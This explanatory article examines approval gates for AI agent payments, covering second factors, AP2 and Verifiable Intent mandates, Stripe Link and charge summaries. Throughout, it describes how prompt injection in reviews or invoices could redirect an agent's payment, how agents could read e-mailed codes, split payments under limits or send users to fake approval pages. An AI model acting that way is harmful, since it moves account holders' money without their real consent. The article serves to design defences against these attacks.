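# Approval Gates for Payments Made by AI Assistants: Second Factors, Charge Summaries and Short-Lived Approvals

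## What an approval gate for payments is

An approval gate for payments stops an AI assistant before it buys something, transfers money or changes a subscription, and lets it continue only if the account holder agrees. Gates apply only to agents, which are assistants that can act on websites, apps or accounts for a person rather than just answer questions. The person who receives the request, normally the account holder, is the approver. A gate has three parts. A second factor, which is a proof of identity of a different kind from the first (such as a fingerprint added to a password), shows that the account holder agreed. A charge summary lists the payee, amount, purpose and terms before the approver decides. An expiry ends the approval if nobody uses it in time.

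Payments need such a check because, according to Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), existing payment systems assume "a human is directly clicking 'buy' on a trusted website". That click was decent evidence that the customer was present, had the price in front of them and wanted the goods. When software does the clicking, that evidence has to come from somewhere else.

Companies set different limits on purchases by AI assistants. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, from making purchases or executing trades, even after the user has approved its plan for a task. According to Google's *The new era of browsing* (2026), auto browse, the feature that lets its Gemini model carry out tasks on web pages in Chrome, is designed to pause for confirmation before tasks such as a purchase. Link, a consumer wallet run by the payments company Stripe, requires approval for every purchase.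 Users are responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Link also holds customers responsible, even if the agent buys a different product from the one it first showed them.

### How an agent gets the power to pay

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with a card that the account holder has already saved with a shop. The agent can then pay without the card number, as long as it reaches the checkout while the account holder's session is still active and presses the button to place the order.

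A logged-in account gives an agent the same power over payment apps, streaming services and banks' websites. Google explains that an agent working in the user's own Chrome browser can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in, and that with permission it can use saved logins to open more. Google's password manager does not share the passwords with the model, but the agent can still act inside the sessions they open. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), South (2025) points out that browser agents in effect impersonate the user. They bypass the controls that services build into their programming interfaces, and a site can hardly tell the agent's actions from the person's.

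On this route, the gate usually has to sit in the browser or in the agent, and the choice affects how reliable it is. According to 9to5Google, Google's design runs a deterministic check before the agent opens a banking site, in which fixed code compares the address with a list. Before a purchase or payment, the agent "will try to pause". That is a weaker commitment, because a pause that depends on the model recognising a payment can fail when the model is confused or someone has deliberately misled it.

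The account holder links the agent to a wallet once, through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another account without learning its password. Stripe's *Authorize your agent with Link Agent Wallet* treats this as a separate step before any purchase, and the connection alone does not let the agent buy anything. The agent has to ask for approval each time, and it never receives the customer's real card details, as Hill explained in *Giving agents the ability to pay* when Stripe launched the product. Hill also wrote that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval, so Stripe may not always require approval for every purchase.

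The remaining route is an interface at the bank through which the agent's software can order a transfer without a web page. South wants these interfaces to follow FAPI, a hardened version of OAuth with stronger checks on the software that connects, access tokens that only their rightful sender can use, and strict logging of consent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes designs for cryptocurrency agents in which the language model directly controls the private keys to a wallet. Unless the wallet enforces its own limits, no outside party can hold a payment for approval.

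### Authentication, authorisation and the payment credential

Authentication establishes who is asking. South notes that when an agent asks, both the software's identity and that of the person it acts for need checking. Authorisation determines what is allowed, which for a payment means whether this agent may pay this payee, up to this amount, now. The payment credential is the card number or token the agent pays with once it has approval.

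People confuse the three because an ordinary online purchase combines them. Suppose a shopper signs in to a shoe store on Monday, and on Thursday her agent orders a pair in the same session. The store has authenticated her and holds a working card, but she may not have authorised the purchase.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the three to different roles. A Trusted Surface, a screen run by fixed code with no language model in it, obtains the user's informed consent and a signed mandate. The mandate is the machine-readable record of what the user authorised. A Credential Provider releases a payment credential only after verifying the mandate. The merchant checks that the order matches the one it offered. One company may play several of these roles. Mastercard's Agent Pay similarly combines a token in place of the card number, authentication, and a record of the consumer's intent,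 according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*.

Ordinary card payments lack that record. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely share what a consumer authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a way for them to do so. Merchants may have to prove that the cardholder authorised a payment an agent started. *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicts that many merchants will use their existing fraud controls to block agents until they have an accepted form of proof.

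### Three requests

Take three things an account holder might ask an agent to do.

The first is to buy running shoes for $120 plus $11 shipping. This is a single card payment of $131 that commits the buyer to nothing later, and it is fairly easy to undo. The buyer can return the shoes, or dispute the charge with the card issuer and seek a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant.

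The second is to send $2,000 to a contractor by bank transfer. This too is one payment with no later charges, but South lists bank transfers among high-stakes, irreversible actions. If the money goes to the wrong account, getting it back depends largely on the account holder's goodwill and the banks' efforts.

The third is to move a streaming subscription from a free trial to a paid annual plan. The user agrees to pay for a year and, under the usual terms, to renew every year until someone cancels. Cancelling stops the next charge, but the provider's refund policy determines whether the user gets the last one back. If a card is already on file, the change may take one click on a settings page, with no checkout or card form, so a gate that checks only for those would miss it.

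### The shoe purchase, step by step

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the developer documentation for Link's wallet, includes the shoe order as a worked example with the same prices. Little in the sequence is specific to Link.

1. The agent proposes. It finds the shoes and sends Link a spend request with the seller's name and web address, the item, the shipping charge, the $131 total and a short explanation of the purchase.
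2. The gate holds. The request sits in a pending state while the agent checks back every couple of seconds. The agent has no card yet, so it cannot pay by this route whatever it decides.
3. The approver sees the charge summary on Link's website or in its app. The explanation has to run to at least 100 characters, and the agent's side writes it.
4. The approver proves their identity with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey (a cryptographic key that a device unlocks for its owner). Link does not accept a password here.
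5. Link places a hold for $131 on the customer's own card or account and releases a limited credential to the agent: a card number that works once.
6. The agent enters the number at the checkout and the payment completes. If the approver declines, or does not answer within 30 minutes, the request dies and no money moves. An approved card that the agent never uses lapses too.

Some checkouts show shipping or tax only after the buyer has entered card details, so the $11 might turn out to be $19. The agent then has to submit the new total of $139, and the customer has to approve again. Stripe can raise the limit only if the agent has not already used the card successfully, and it does not guarantee the increase.

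Other firms have built similar gates. Anchorage has the agent submit an amount, currency and description, then issues a single-use credential limited to one merchant. At the Indian payments company Cashfree, the agent's tools can read an order but cannot change it, and the customer approves and authenticates the payment as usual. According to CiOL's *Cashfree Brings WebMCP To Checkout As AI Agent Payments Go Live*, live transactions start on 6 November 2026.

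AP2 adds signatures to the sequence because its designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. The merchant signs the order, and the user's mandate carries a cryptographic fingerprint of that exact order. This is called binding, and it makes the approval invalid for any other payee, amount or order. For times when the user is away, AP2 also has a mode in which the user signs a set of limits in advance. The agent then signs the final order with its own key, and fixed code checks the order against the limits. The user still makes a decision in this mode, but does so before the exact item and price are known.

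### What the gate is meant to catch

An approval gate is mainly meant to guard against six failures. One is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in content an agent reads so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions. For example, a product review might contain a hidden instruction to buy from a different seller.

| Failure | Second factor | Charge summary | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
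| Misunderstood instruction | No help: the right person approves the wrong thing | Helps if it names the item and the approver reads it | No help |
| Wrong item or payee | No help alone; with binding, it exposes a swap made after approval | Helps if the error shows in the item or payee line | No help |
| Price changed | Helps only by forcing a fresh approval | Helps if it gives the full total | Helps: the price has less time to move |
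| Prompt injection | Stops a payment the agent attempts without asking, but not one the approver accepts | Helps if the agent cannot falsify it | Little help: the attack can finish within minutes |
| Stolen credential | Helps against a stolen password; no help once a thief has a live card number | Helps only if the thief's request reaches the real account holder | Helps: the stolen number soon stops working |
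| Repeated charge | No help: the approver may simply approve twice | Helps if it shows the earlier request | Helps only against late reuse |

The top half of that table depends on the summary, which is an unreliable safeguard. If the agent misreads "trail shoes" as "road shoes" but accurately describes what it chose, the approver may notice the mistake. The card system can't detect it, because a $131 charge at the right shop looks the same for either pair. Link tells customers that their approval covers only the proposed amount.

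Prompt injection is worse, because the agent that writes the explanation may itself be under outside control. The contractor's $2,000 invoice could carry a hidden instruction with a fraudster's account number. The agent would propose the transfer under the contractor's name, the account holder would recognise the job and the sum, and the fingerprint check would work as designed, but the money would go to the fraudster. Signatures do not prevent this. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study that attacked AP2 with prompt injection, finds strong guarantees over what the system executes but no constraint on how the agent reached its decision. Better models lower the odds. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in its own tests of Claude in Chrome with Claude Opus 4.8, but warns that the risk is not zero.

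So the gate depends mostly on what the approver can see, and the protocols do little to help with that. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that both AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe) strengthen the record of what happened and who authorised it, but neither specifies what evidence a person needs in order to approve a payment.

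A thief who has the account holder's password, or control of a connected agent, still has to pass the fingerprint check before a payment is approved. The check doesn't protect a card number copied after approval, but the damage is limited if the number works only once and expires soon. Agents leak card numbers in ways that people do not. Stripe warns developers that card details printed to an agent's ordinary output can persist in the model's transcripts and in application logs, and recommends writing them to a protected file.

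Preventing repeated charges mostly requires a tool outside the three parts. If a connection drops before an agent receives a response, the agent may retry a request that already went through. Stripe handles this with an idempotency key, which the agent attaches to each purchase attempt. If the same key arrives twice, the server returns its first answer and doesn't create another purchase. If the agent generates a new key for the retry, this protection fails, and the account holder gets a second request that looks reasonable. Link advises customers whose approved purchase never completed to check their activity page and the merchant's order history. If no order exists or the request is still active, it advises them to contact support before approving another request for the same thing.

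## Second factors: what they prove and when to require one

A second factor only helps an approval gate if neither the agent nor someone controlling it can supply the factor without the account holder. When people sign in for themselves, the usual threat is a thief at another computer, and a code sent to the owner's inbox protects against that fairly well. An agent is already in the owner's browser and may have the inbox open too, in which case it can read the code.

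### Factors an agent can supply

| Factor | Could the agent supply it? | What a correct answer proves |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, if the browser fills it in or the session is still open | Somebody has the use of the browser |
| Code by text or e-mail | Yes, if the agent can read the inbox or the messages on the computer | Somebody can read the messages |
| Code from an app | No, if the app is on a separate phone; yes, if the agent can open the place where the codes are | Somebody has the phone or the vault |
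| Push approval | No, if it arrives on a separate phone; possibly, if the agent controls that phone | Somebody with the phone tapped yes |
| Passkey on the user's own device | No, if every use needs a fresh fingerprint, face scan or PIN | Somebody who can unlock the device was there |

Passwords fail. An agent in a signed-in browser often doesn't need one, and the browser may fill it in when a site asks again.

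E-mailed codes fail almost as easily. Suppose the shoe shop e-mails a six-digit code before it accepts the $131 order. An agent that also manages the account holder's e-mail can open the message, copy the code and complete the order. The shop receives the correct code, and the account holder may never learn that it asked for one. Texted codes have the same weakness for people who read their text messages on their computers. Keeping the agent out of the inbox would protect e-mailed codes, but many people want an assistant to handle their e-mail.

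An authenticator app computes its codes from a stored secret and the current time, so there is no message for the agent to read. The app passes the test if it is on a phone the agent can't reach. But the agent can ask the user for the code. A user who sees "type your code to finish the order" will probably type it, and the code doesn't specify a payee or amount. The user may think they are approving $131 for shoes when the agent is buying something else.

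A push approval is a prompt on the phone that the user accepts with a tap. The user has no code to copy, and the prompt can show the payee and the amount. But an agent can trigger any number of prompts, and one careless tap is enough to approve a payment.

Passkeys work best. The device signs a fresh challenge after its owner unlocks it, so there is no code to read out. It signs only for the site where the owner registered the key, so a fake page can't collect a usable answer. An agent can press the button that starts the process but can't provide the owner's fingerprint. This protection depends on the service requiring a fresh unlock each time. Otherwise, a password manager that holds the passkey and is already open might sign after a click from the agent. Availability is a bigger problem. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*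 cites figures from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and the identity company HID showing that 93% of organisations have started adopting passkeys but only 13% have deployed them at scale.

Some password managers now let an agent use a one-time code without seeing it. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes 1Password's product for Claude, which shows the user which credential Claude is requesting and why. Once the user approves with a biometric check, 1Password enters the password or code directly into the page, so Claude never sees it. Access ends with the task, and after filling in the form 1Password checks that the page hasn't exposed the secret.

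This protects the secret, but the code no longer proves that the user has a second factor separate from the password. The site counts a correct password and a correct code as two factors, though both may have come from one vault opened with one fingerprint, and anyone who can open that vault has both. The fingerprint is the evidence that a person was present, but the site never receives it. The user also agreed only to a sign-in. If an agent signs in and orders shoes ten minutes later, the code is no evidence that anyone wanted the shoes, so the purchase still needs its own approval.

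### Binding an approval to one order

Even a passkey, used in the ordinary way, shows only that the owner was there, not what they agreed to, because it signs a random challenge. Binding uses a hash to show what they agreed to as well. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a different one.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the sequence for a purchase the user approves in person. With the $131 shoes it runs like this:

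1. The merchant writes out the order, with the shoes at $120, shipping at $11 and the total at $131, and signs it with its private key.
2. The agent puts the hash of that signed order, which we can call H, into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the merchant and contains the order itself. The Payment Mandate is for the companies that move the money, and lists the payee, the card and the amount (as 13100 cents).
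3. The trusted display shows the contents to the account holder, takes a fingerprint or similar proof, and signs both mandates with the user's key.
4. The Credential Provider checks the signature on the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant recomputes the hash of its current order and compares it with H in the Checkout Mandate.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate carries the same hash.

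Checking a signature also involves recomputing a hash of the mandate the user signed, so an edit to any part of the approval shows up, as does an edit to the order.

If shipping rises to $19 after the account holder has approved, the merchant has to sign a new order for $139, and its hash is no longer H. At step 5 the two strings differ and the merchant refuses. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which fits AP2 into a wider standard for orders placed through agents, has an error code for an approval that belongs to a different checkout. The agent can't repair the approval by changing 13100 to 13900, because that would invalidate the user's signature and the agent doesn't have the user's key to sign again.

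Changing the payee fails for similar reasons. If the agent edits the payee line, the signature is no longer valid. If it takes the unaltered Payment Mandate to another shop, the mandate still names the shoe shop, and H doesn't match any order the other shop has signed. Paying another shop requires a new approval with a new fingerprint.

This works only if every party runs the checks. If the Credential Provider released an ordinary card number at step 4, the number would work at any shop that doesn't use AP2, however carefully the user had signed. The parties also have to format the order identically, because a difference in spacing alone can change the hash. The Universal Commerce Protocol prescribes a standard format so that a card network can reproduce the signed data months later.

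Hashes can leak information too. The Credential Provider sees H but not the order, and it could hash likely orders until one matched. AP2 addresses this by requiring randomness in the merchant's signature, but its documents are inconsistent about how. One passage rules out a class of signature algorithms, while another accepts any algorithm if the order contains enough random data. The Universal Commerce Protocol notes this contradiction, which remains unresolved.

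### AP2's roles and the trusted display

Besides the Trusted Surface, the Credential Provider and the Merchant, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* has two roles: the Shopping Agent, which finds the goods and assembles the order, and the Merchant Payment Processor, which takes the payment and checks that the credential was meant for that order.

A language model may handle messages for any of the five roles except the Trusted Surface, though fixed code must do all the checking. The Trusted Surface is excluded because AP2's designers assume that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, according to the security notes in its documentation. If a model composed the approval screen, injected text could make the screen show $131 for shoes when the mandate was for something else, and the account holder would approve the wrong mandate with their fingerprint.

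AP2 accepts a wallet, a bank's app, a browser or a phone's operating system as the trusted display. It also accepts a part of the shopping agent's own app that runs on fixed code, so the rule does not require a separate company or device.

AP2 also allows two arrangements for the signing key. In one, a bank or card network issues the user a digital credential, and the user's wallet signs with the key attached to it. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user consents. The second arrangement is easier to set up because the user needs no credential in advance, but it is weaker evidence because the merchant sees the company's signature and has to trust that a person consented and that the agent couldn't reach the key. AP2 forbids giving the agent that access, but a merchant can't confirm from the signature that the company complied. AP2 mentions passkeys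 only as a possible later option for the user's key.

The displayed content also needs checking, because the Shopping Agent prepares it. AP2's example wallet request contains the confirmation screen text and the mandates to be signed as separate items. A wallet that showed the text without comparing it with the mandates could display one total and sign another.

A fingerprint shows that the person was present, but no second factor shows that they understood what they approved, even when the screen is accurate and the signature covers the exact order. AP2 presents the mandates and receipts as evidence, in a dispute, of what the user saw. They are good evidence of what the screen displayed, but the account holder could have tapped without reading and produced the same signature.

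### Signing an order or signing limits

In AP2's direct mode, the account holder signs a finished order, as in the six steps above. In its autonomous mode, the account holder signs limits in advance and doesn't have to be present when the agent buys. The usual example is buying something that sells out quickly, such as concert tickets. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* identifies this mode as the main addition in version 0.2.

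For the shoes, the limits might be one pair, in either of two models, from this shop, for no more than $150. AP2 can also limit which card the agent uses, when it pays, how often it repeats the purchase and how much it spends in total. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so other software can't use them. Once the agent has found the shoes at $131 and signed the final mandates, the merchant checks the shop and the items, and the Credential Provider checks the payee and the amount. If either can't evaluate a limit, it has to refuse, and the purchase can go back to the account holder for direct approval.

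The fingerprint therefore covers any purchase within the limits, so an agent under an attacker's influence could buy the worse model, or pay $149 when a price of $131 was available. AP2 allows this by design and relies on the limits to cap the loss.

An agent could get around that cap by signing two separate $140 orders under the same $150 limit, since each would look valid by itself. AP2 forbids the agent from trying a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first, and suggests having fixed code protect the agent's signing key. But the Credential Provider, the card network and the payment processor may refuse an overlapping order but don't have to. Requiring them to refuse would be safer, since the design already treats the agent as a potential attacker.

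AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its own example gives 100.50. A developer who copied that style and wrote 150 for a $150 limit would authorise only $1.50.

### Verifiable Intent's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, builds a similar proof in up to three layers, each with its own lifetime.

- **Layer 1** comes from the credential provider. It links the user's identity and card to a key on the user's device.
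- **Layer 2** comes from the user, who signs with that device key. In immediate mode they sign the final order and payment, and the agent only passes them on. In autonomous mode they sign limits, together with the agent's key.
- **Layer 3** exists only in autonomous mode. The agent signs the payment details for the card network and the order for the merchant, and both carry the same hash so that nobody can combine one with a different purchase.

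Verifiable Intent differs from AP2 mainly in that the user's device key signs in both modes, while AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for the user. According to the FIDO Alliance, the consumer must complete a biometric step before an agent can buy anything. This makes Verifiable Intent the stricter design on the test for factors.

Mastercard also says that software can enforce the amount, payee and merchant, but that the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. If two pairs of shoes differ only in being described as "trail" or "road", nothing in the chain will stop the agent from buying the wrong pair. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, expects merchants to use the record to decide whether an autonomous purchase needs more confirmation from the customer.

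Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, an agent signs its messages so that merchants can tell approved agents from hostile bots. The signature identifies the agent, but a gate still needs the account holder's approval. On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced a joint framework for identifying agents across their networks, according to Forkast.

### Where the FIDO and EMVCo work stands

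Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, which plans to turn them into shared standards. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* describes two working groups. One, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how users delegate to agents and the boundary between a user's actions and an agent's. The other, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is reviewing the two specifications for payments. Google is transferring ownership of AP2, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*. AP2 is still at version 0.2, and Mastercard published Verifiable Intent as draft 0.1, so companies building on either should expect changes.

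On 1 September, EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework for card payments by agents that aims to fill a gap left by signatures, and invited comments until 30 September. Its central proposal is a set of "Intent Services", a shared record where the parties to a payment could register what a consumer authorised and look it up before, during and after the transaction.

The need for a shared record is clearest with budgets. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases stay within the budget, but the fourth exceeds it, even though the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 has a budget limit, but a company that handles only some of the purchases can't keep the running total. Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, presents the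 shared record as a complement to cryptographic proofs such as Verifiable Intent.

None of this is compulsory yet. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that EMVCo isn't creating a new rule for subscriptions. EMVCo may later add ways to identify the agent and to mark a transaction as agent-made. It has also drafted a digital card credential, which AP2's wallet example already uses. Public review of the draft ran until 23 July 2026.

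### When to ask

An agent should need a second factor, such as a fingerprint, for some payments but not all. Requiring one for every bus ticket would make the agent useless, and never requiring one would be dangerous. A sensible gate has three levels: the agent acts freely within a budget, the account holder confirms with a tap, or the account holder provides a second factor. Moving to the third level because the risk is higher is called step-up. Four features of the payment determine the level.

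| | Free within a budget | Plain confirmation | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Small, and the running total fits | More than the account holder usually spends | Large enough to hurt |
| Payee | Paid before | New shop, paid by card | New recipient of a transfer, or changed bank details |
| Recurring charge | None | Renewal on the same terms | New subscription or higher price |
| Reversibility | Easy refund | Refund with some cost or effort | Hard or impossible to recover |

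When a payment fits more than one row, the strictest row should apply. The shoes come from a shop the account holder has used before, so a budget or a tap could be enough to approve them. The contractor's $2,000 transfer needs a second factor even if he is a familiar payee, because the money is hard to recover. The annual streaming plan also needs one, even if the first charge is small.

Fixed code should do this grading, ideally at the wallet or the bank, since a misled agent would also misjudge the risk. The code should also total payments over time. Otherwise, an agent could split $2,000 into twenty payments of $100. Payment law may require a second factor even where this table does not. Under AP2, the card issuer, the Credential Provider or the merchant can also challenge a payment through existing systems such as 3-D Secure, in which the bank asks the cardholder to authenticate during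 checkout. The account holder must then respond on a trusted display.

The amounts in such a table are a matter of judgement, but a simple rule helps to set them:

**Ask when p × c × L is greater than the cost of attention.**

Here p is the chance that the agent's request is wrong, c is the catch rate, or the share of bad requests the approver refuses, and L is the loss if a bad payment goes through. Their product is the average loss the approver prevents per request.

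Suppose p = 0.5% and L = $400. Without a gate, the average loss is $2 per payment. If the approver catches 14% of bad requests, asking saves an average of $0.28 per payment. At 75%, it saves $1.50. Twenty seconds of the approver's attention costs about $0.17 at $30 an hour, so asking saves more than it costs in both cases. These inputs are illustrative, as are the losses used below to apply the rule to the three requests with the same p.

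| Request | Loss if wrong | Worth of asking at c = 14% | Worth of asking at c = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes, returnable | $15 in postage and effort | $0.01 | $0.06 |
| Streaming plan at $120 a year, unnoticed for three years | $360 | $0.25 | $1.35 |
| Transfer to contractor | $2,000 | $1.40 | $7.50 |

The loss can be very different from the price. Buying a returnable $131 pair of shoes puts perhaps $15 at risk, while a $120 subscription puts $360 at risk if nobody notices the renewals. On these figures, the shoes don't justify an interruption. With a careful approver, asking for approval would become worthwhile once about 1.5% of the agent's orders were wrong. Prompt injection can also make the estimate of p wrong, because an attacker chooses which payment to corrupt and will prefer a large one.

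The rule covers whether to interrupt someone. Whether to add a second factor is a separate decision with less at stake. If a fingerprint takes three more seconds, that time is worth about 2.5 cents. On a $400 payment, the fingerprint is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 16,000 chance that the agent or a thief would otherwise answer the request. So when account holders are already being interrupted to confirm a large payment, the gate might as well require a fingerprint. Plain confirmation makes most sense when the possible loss is small or the person has no suitable device.

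### Approving every charge or delegating a budget

Link asks its customers to approve every purchase, while AP2's autonomous mode is designed so that people don't have to. There are good arguments for both approaches.

The case for approving every charge is that only a signature on a finished order fixes who gets paid, how much and for what. With a budget, the account holder approves spending before knowing any of that. An attacker who takes over an agent with a $300 grocery budget can spend the money without further approval by staying within the limits. Fixed code can check whether a purchase fits those limits, but not whether the account holder wanted it. Many consumers seem to share this caution. PYMNTS found that 56% would let agents search and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorise payments.

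Budgets are useful because the account holder's attention is limited. Suppose an agent makes 25 payments a month, 20 with $400 at risk and 5 with $2,000, and that p is again 0.5%. If the account holder reviews only the five large ones and catches 75% of the bad requests, the gate saves about $37 a month after the cost of their time. If they review all 25 and approval fatigue lowers the catch rate to 14%, it saves about $8. Each small request still passes the rule by itself, since reviewing it saves an average of $0.28 and takes $0.17 worth of time. Together, though, the small requests make the gate less effective because they use up attention needed for the large payments. A budget also limits losses when nobody is paying attention.

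So the disagreement depends mostly on how far the catch rate falls as requests increase. A person may give their twenty-fifth approval of the month less carefully than their first. In this example, asking about everything is the better policy if the approver still catches at least about 45% of bad requests, and the worse one otherwise.

I think budgets suit repeat purchases from named shops that give refunds, and that new payees, new subscriptions and bank transfers should stay outside them, whatever the amount. The budget should also run through a single wallet or card issuer until something like EMVCo's shared record exists. Without such a record, no one can see when a budget spread over several cards has run out.

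## Charge summaries: what the person approving should see

An account holder asked to approve an agent's payment usually learns about it from a single screen, and may be seeing the size, shipping charge and address for the first time. People who shop for themselves have already picked the size, seen the shipping charge and typed in the address before they reach the final screen, so they only need a reminder.

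Ordinary payment screens tend to suit people who do their own shopping. Apple's *Checkout and payment*, from an older edition of its design guidelines, advises shops not to list the products on the Apple Pay payment sheet, and to settle colour and size before the customer reaches the payment button. That works for a customer who has just filled the basket, but a customer whose agent filled it needs to see the list.

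### The fields and who should write them

A full charge summary has nine fields, each of which can expose a different error. Nearly all of these fields have a better source than the agent.

| Field | Error it can expose | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | A lookalike shop or a fraudster's account | Bank or wallet |
| Final total and currency | A price rise, a misplaced decimal point, the wrong kind of dollar | Merchant |
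| Items and quantities | Road shoes instead of trail shoes, two pairs instead of one | Merchant |
| Shipping, tax and fees | Express delivery or a tip that nobody wanted | Merchant |
| Funding account | A business card paying for a private purchase | Bank or wallet |
| Delivery address | An old home, or a stranger's | Merchant, as entered at its checkout |
| Refund terms | A sale with no returns | Merchant |
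| Original instruction | An agent that has drifted from its task | The user's own message, copied word for word |
| Differences from the instruction | A substitution or a broken limit | Fixed code, where it can make the comparison |

Merchants are a good source for prices and terms, because they have to honour what they offered, but a poor source for their own identity. Apple recommends putting the business name on the same line as the total, and using the name that will appear on the bank statement. But in reply to a developer called ow-f, an Apple engineer explained that the payment sheet takes this name from the payment request, while the receipt in Apple's Wallet uses the one the merchant registered with Apple. The customer therefore sees the better-sourced name only after paying. An approval gate should show it before the person approves the payment.

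US banks already offer a "request for payment", in which a business sends a bill to the customer's banking app and the customer taps to approve it. According to *6 ways to future-proof for FedNow's latest update*, by the payments consultancy RedCompass Labs, the Federal Reserve's guidance requires the sender's bank to fill in the business's name, and the business must not be able to alter it. An agent proposing a payment should face the same restriction.

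Currency is easy to overlook. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, the merchant chooses the currency based on the buyer's address and location, and Stripe's Link wallet assumes US dollars if the agent doesn't specify one. An agent that entered a Canadian shop's C$131 order as 131, with no currency, would ask the customer to approve considerably more than the order costs.

The delivery address deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an attacker can steal the goods by changing only the address and leaving the shop, item and price the same.

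When a merchant signs its order, the summary can take most of these fields from the order. The Universal Commerce Protocol requires a signed order to include the items, the totals, the currency and links to the merchant's terms. The agent's platform has to verify the signature before it shows the order to the user. But the refund policy is optional. If the merchant leaves it out, the approver gets only a link to the terms, which few people will open from an approval screen.

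The last two fields depend on the user's exact words. If a user typed "trail shoes" and the agent misread it as "road shoes", the agent's paraphrase would match the wrong order. Software should therefore copy the message from the chat without passing it through the model. Comparing the message with the order is harder. Fixed code can check a price limit that the user set as a separate number, but it can't determine whether charcoal counts as dark grey. A second language model could judge that, and if it read only the instruction and the merchant's order, text hidden elsewhere on the web couldn't influence it. The summary should still label the second model's answer as a model's opinion.

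### Why the agent's explanation is the weakest source

Only the agent can explain why it chose one shop over another, so its explanation has some use. But the approver's job is to check the agent's work, and the agent's explanation repeats whatever the agent got wrong. If an attacker controls the agent, the attacker in effect writes the explanation. A well-written explanation shouldn't reassure the approver, because language models write just as fluently when they are mistaken.

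A wallet should put the agent's explanation last, in a separate box with a label such as "Written by your assistant. Not checked." The box should accept only plain text without links. Otherwise an agent could write "Verified payee: Example Store" in the style of the lines the wallet has checked. The wallet could also reject an explanation if it mentions an amount or account number that differs from the checked fields.

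### Stripe's Link wallet

Link's approval screen depends heavily on text from the agent. Stripe tells developers that the customer reads the agent's explanation, a "context" of at least 100 characters, when deciding whether to approve the payment.

The minimum length doesn't guarantee useful information. In Stripe's example, the context for the $131 shoes meets the minimum without giving a size or colour. It does mention that the customer picked the shoes after comparing three options with the assistant, which the customer may remember but Link can't check.

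Stripe's *Creating Payment Credentials*, a file of instructions for agents that use the wallet, requires more. Before requesting approval, the agent must know the final total, including shipping and tax, and details such as size, colour and shipping option. Stripe warns that the user may not recognise the purchase otherwise. But the agent is a language model that may not follow these instructions, and the request form doesn't enforce them.

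Agents can choose whether to add line items and totals to the screen. A line item needs only a name, but can also include the quantity, unit price, description, product code and a picture. Totals come from a fixed list of types, including subtotal, tax, shipping, fee and tip. The agent fills in all of these. There is no field for the delivery address, refund terms or a renewal price. An agent can look up the addresses saved in the wallet and use one at checkout, but the approver will see which one only if the agent mentions it.

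Some ways of paying rely less on the agent. If the shop's checkout accepts a token from Link instead of a card number, Link identifies the seller itself. Stripe's *Pay machine-payment businesses* describes purchases in which the agent pays a seller's software directly, without a checkout page. The amount and currency then come from the seller's payment demand, but the agent still writes the context.

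Link says it requires a biometric check so that only a human can approve. But the agent gives the customer the URL of the approval page, and a misled agent could give them the URL of a fake one. Stripe has agents recommend the Link app, which is safer because the customer can open it without following the agent's URL.

When a price rise leads to a second approval, Link tries to increase the hold on the customer's card. If it can't, the agent can still use the request at the old amount, or cancel it and start again. The command that raises the amount can also change the seller's web address, the currency, the customer's card and the line items. Stripe's documentation describes renewed approval only for a higher amount, but a gate should require it whenever the payee, item, delivery address or terms change.

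Despite all these fields, customers approve only the proposed amount, according to Link's help page, and they remain responsible if the agent buys a different product. In its guidance on completed purchases, Link says it won't review refund requests made because the agent chose a product, merchant or option the customer didn't intend. It sends those customers to the company behind the agent. Link may give refunds for other problems, such as a duplicate charge or a payment that went through without biometric approval, up to $500 per transaction.

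Link also has no access to the order details, so it can't check that the agent ordered what the screen showed. The product lines help the customer decide but don't limit what the agent can buy.

### Order, length and maximum amounts

An approver may look at the screen for only a few seconds. Apple recommends writing lines that people can understand at a glance, putting one item on each line where possible, and leaving out anything inessential. For example, a shipping address on an order for an e-mailed gift card could make the buyer expect a parcel.

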